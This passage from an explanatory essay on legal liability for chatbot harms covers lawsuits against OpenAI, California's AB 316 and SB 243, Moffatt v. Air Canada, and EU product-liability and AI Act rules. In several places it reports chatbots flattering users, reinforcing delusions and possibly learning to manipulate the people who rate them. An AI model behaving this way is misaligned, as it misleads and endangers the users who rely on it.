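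In November 2026 OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss the lawsuits. It argued that chatbot conversations are protected speech, that ChatGPT is a dynamic online service rather than a product, and that the company had no duty to alert the police. California requires psychotherapists to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens, but OpenAI pointed out that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also said that none of the account's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, scheduled a hearing for 17 December on whether the case belongs in British Columbia and on a newspaper publisher's request to unseal records.

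OpenAI made related arguments about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company said that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

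These cases could affect how closely companies watch for harm after release. If reading a flagged conversation creates a duty to warn, companies have a reason not to read it. If the law instead held companies responsible for what reasonable monitoring would have revealed, it would remove that reason but also encourage them to read more private conversations.

### Lawsuits by states

State governments have instead relied mainly on consumer protection law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) each filed a case in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight cases share lawyers and long identical passages. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were harmful,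 especially to children. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

The states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. OpenAI has acknowledged that one update was sycophantic, but this does not prove that it meant to manipulate users, because a company can make a model flattering by trusting users' ratings too much, without wanting anyone to become dependent. Evidence that managers valued daily return visits and launched a version despite staff concerns about flattery would help the states more than examples of flattery.

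Under consumer protection law, a state can generally seek penalties for misleading claims without proving that the product caused a particular death. Proving this is the most difficult part of the families' cases. However, penalties paid to a state don't necessarily compensate the families.

The states' cases resemble earlier ones against social media companies. Bernard and Hendrix mention an August 2026 settlement with Meta over teenagers' use of social media. That settlement may have encouraged the states to sue OpenAI, but it did not involve a ruling on chatbots.

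### California's statutes and Congress

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, developers and deployers may not argue in their defense that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The law applies to any defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff.

AB 316 bars one defense but doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. If someone sued over a chatbot like Tay, the law would prevent the developer from arguing in its defense that the bot had taught itself to be abusive. The developer could still argue that it had no reason to expect a coordinated attack and that the attackers were partly at fault.

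Senate Bill 243, which took effect on the same day, places duties on operators of companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, so the carpet retailer's assistant would be exempt. An operator must have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must tell the user that the chatbot is an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexually explicit material.

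Under SB 243, a person injured by an operator's violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law gives deployers clear duties even when they did not train the model. But it does not prohibit flattery or training on approval, so a companion chatbot could display every required reminder and still agree with nearly everything its user believes.

The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers for defective design or failure to warn. Deployers could be liable as developers if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Supporters of pre-emption instead want federal law to override state law and set a single national standard. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and that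 December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state's statutes or its law of negligence. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 did not wait for federal rules (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

### Air Canada's chatbot

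Most of the American defendants trained the models they offered to the public. A Canadian decision deals more directly with a company's responsibility for a chatbot on its own website. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower fare within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy, which was explained on another page of its website, did not allow applications after travel.

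In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this a remarkable submission because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

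The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal heard nothing about how the chatbot worked or who had built it. But its reasoning would apply equally to a chatbot that had learned the wrong answer from customers' ratings, since Air Canada would still have chosen to offer it to the public. The case was unusually easy to prove because Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, the airline's written policy contradicted it, and his loss was the difference between two fares.

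### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union has largely settled whether software is a product. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers software however a company supplies it, including as an online service. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so harm from GPT-4o in 2025 falls under older rules. The new rules can cover an older system if a later update, or its own continued learning, substantially modifies it.

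The directive makes manufacturers liable, without proof of negligence, when a product is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release affects the product. The preamble states that "a manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. This is the opposite of what Matthias concluded from the unpredictability of learning machines, although the directive concerns compensation rather than blame.

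A manufacturer can ordinarily escape liability by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, updates or a lack of necessary safety updates within its control. This exception covers most of what can go wrong after release with a chatbot that the developer runs on its own computers.

Manufacturers still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect. They are judged against the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, even if the company didn't have it. This standard applies for as long as the product remains under the manufacturer's control, so a developer can't rely on what researchers knew on the day of release. Researchers published tests for sycophancy in 2022, so the defence would probably fail for a chatbot released in 2027 that flattered its users in familiar ways. It might succeed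 for a new kind of failure. Member states may also remove the defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify it.

The directive also limits how far companies can pass responsibility to each other. If a defective component makes a product defective, the injured person can generally claim against the makers of both, and each is liable for the full amount. Neither can use a contract to exclude its liability to that person. A company that substantially modifies somebody else's product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. A retailer that retrained a model on its customers' ratings might therefore count as a manufacturer, depending on how much the retraining changed the product's safety. An attack by outsiders doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim if a defect also contributed to the harm.

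The directive limits claims over a chatbot's bad advice in two ways. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not a ruined friendship. Its preamble also states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided under the old directive that printing a dangerous health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. The tip told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue that a chatbot's bad advice is likewise only information. A claimant could respond that a newspaper doesn't generate its advice in response to the reader, and that the defect lies in software that tends to produce dangerous replies. Conway drew nearly the same distinction in Florida, and European courts will have to decide whether a learned tendency counts as information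 or as a defect in the software.

### Providers, deployers and feedback loops

The EU's AI Act sets safety duties that companies must meet whether or not anyone suffers harm. It places most of them on providers, which develop an AI system or have one developed, and put it on the market under their own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its authority. These definitions differ slightly from everyday usage. A toy maker that builds OpenAI's model into a bear and sells the bear under its own brand would probably be the provider of the bear's AI system, while OpenAI would be the provider of the underlying model.

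The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, report serious incidents and assign competent people to oversee it. A deployer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or makes another system high-risk by changing its purpose.

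Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system that keeps learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs. For example, if an employer's program ranks job applicants and learns from managers' decisions, which the rankings influence, the program's provider would have to break this feedback loop or limit its effects.

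The rule describes the problem well but covers few of the systems that have failed in this way. A general-purpose chatbot is not normally high-risk, and the carpet retailer's assistant certainly isn't. It is also unclear whether a model "continues to learn" if its weights stay fixed until the developer retrains it on users' ratings. The rule doesn't apply yet either, because amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

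A separate ban, in force since February 2025, covers systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. It applies whether the distortion was the purpose or only the effect. The ban could apply to a chatbot that has learned to manipulate the people who reward it, but to apply it to ordinary flattery, a regulator would have to show that flattery is a manipulative technique.

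The AI Act doesn't give injured people a right to compensation. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier, partly by letting courts presume a causal link between a company's fault and what its system did. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims, such as those against a deployer that is not a manufacturer, depend on each country's own law.

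### Learned behaviour and proof of causation

Under strict product liability, a plaintiff must prove that the finished chatbot was unreasonably dangerous and caused the harm, but not which part of the training made it flatter people. This helps plaintiffs in cases such as the GPT-4o update, where even OpenAI offered only an early assessment of how several changes had combined. A plaintiff who alleges negligence must also show what the company did wrong, which may depend on how it instructed raters, how much weight it gave thumbs-up ratings and what testers warned it about.

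Neither kind of claim removes the need to show that the chatbot made a difference to the person who was harmed. Civil courts usually ask whether this is more likely than not. Statistics about a chatbot's users may be too weak to prove it, even when they show that an update was harmful. If an update raises the rate of some harm, the chance that it caused any one case is roughly

(new rate − old rate) / new rate

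In the earlier example, 7 users in 10,000 showed signs of crisis with the old version and 8 with the new one. The chance that the update caused a given crisis among users of the new version is therefore 1/8, or 12.5%. All eight people would lose if they sued with only this evidence, although the update had harmed one of them. The chance would pass 50% only if the new rate exceeded 14 in 10,000. The formula assumes that the update prevented no crises and did not worsen those that would have happened anyway, which is not safe to assume about a chatbot.

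Plaintiffs therefore depend on evidence about the individual. Wan's parents may have an advantage if they can prove what they allege, because doctors know what can happen when someone stops a seizure drug. Causation is harder to prove when the alleged harm is a delusion or a suicide, because the user's own beliefs shaped the chatbot's replies. The company can argue that the user led the conversation, the family can argue that the chatbot kept strengthening an idea that would otherwise have faded, and in a feedback loop both can be true.

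European claimants will get some help to prove their case. If they present a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Such rules could eventually include the AI Act's rule on feedback loops. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company then has to disprove it.

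These presumptions suit questions about the model better than questions about the user. An expert with access to old versions could replay a conversation and show that an earlier model would have urged the person to call a doctor, but no company record can show whether the person would have called.
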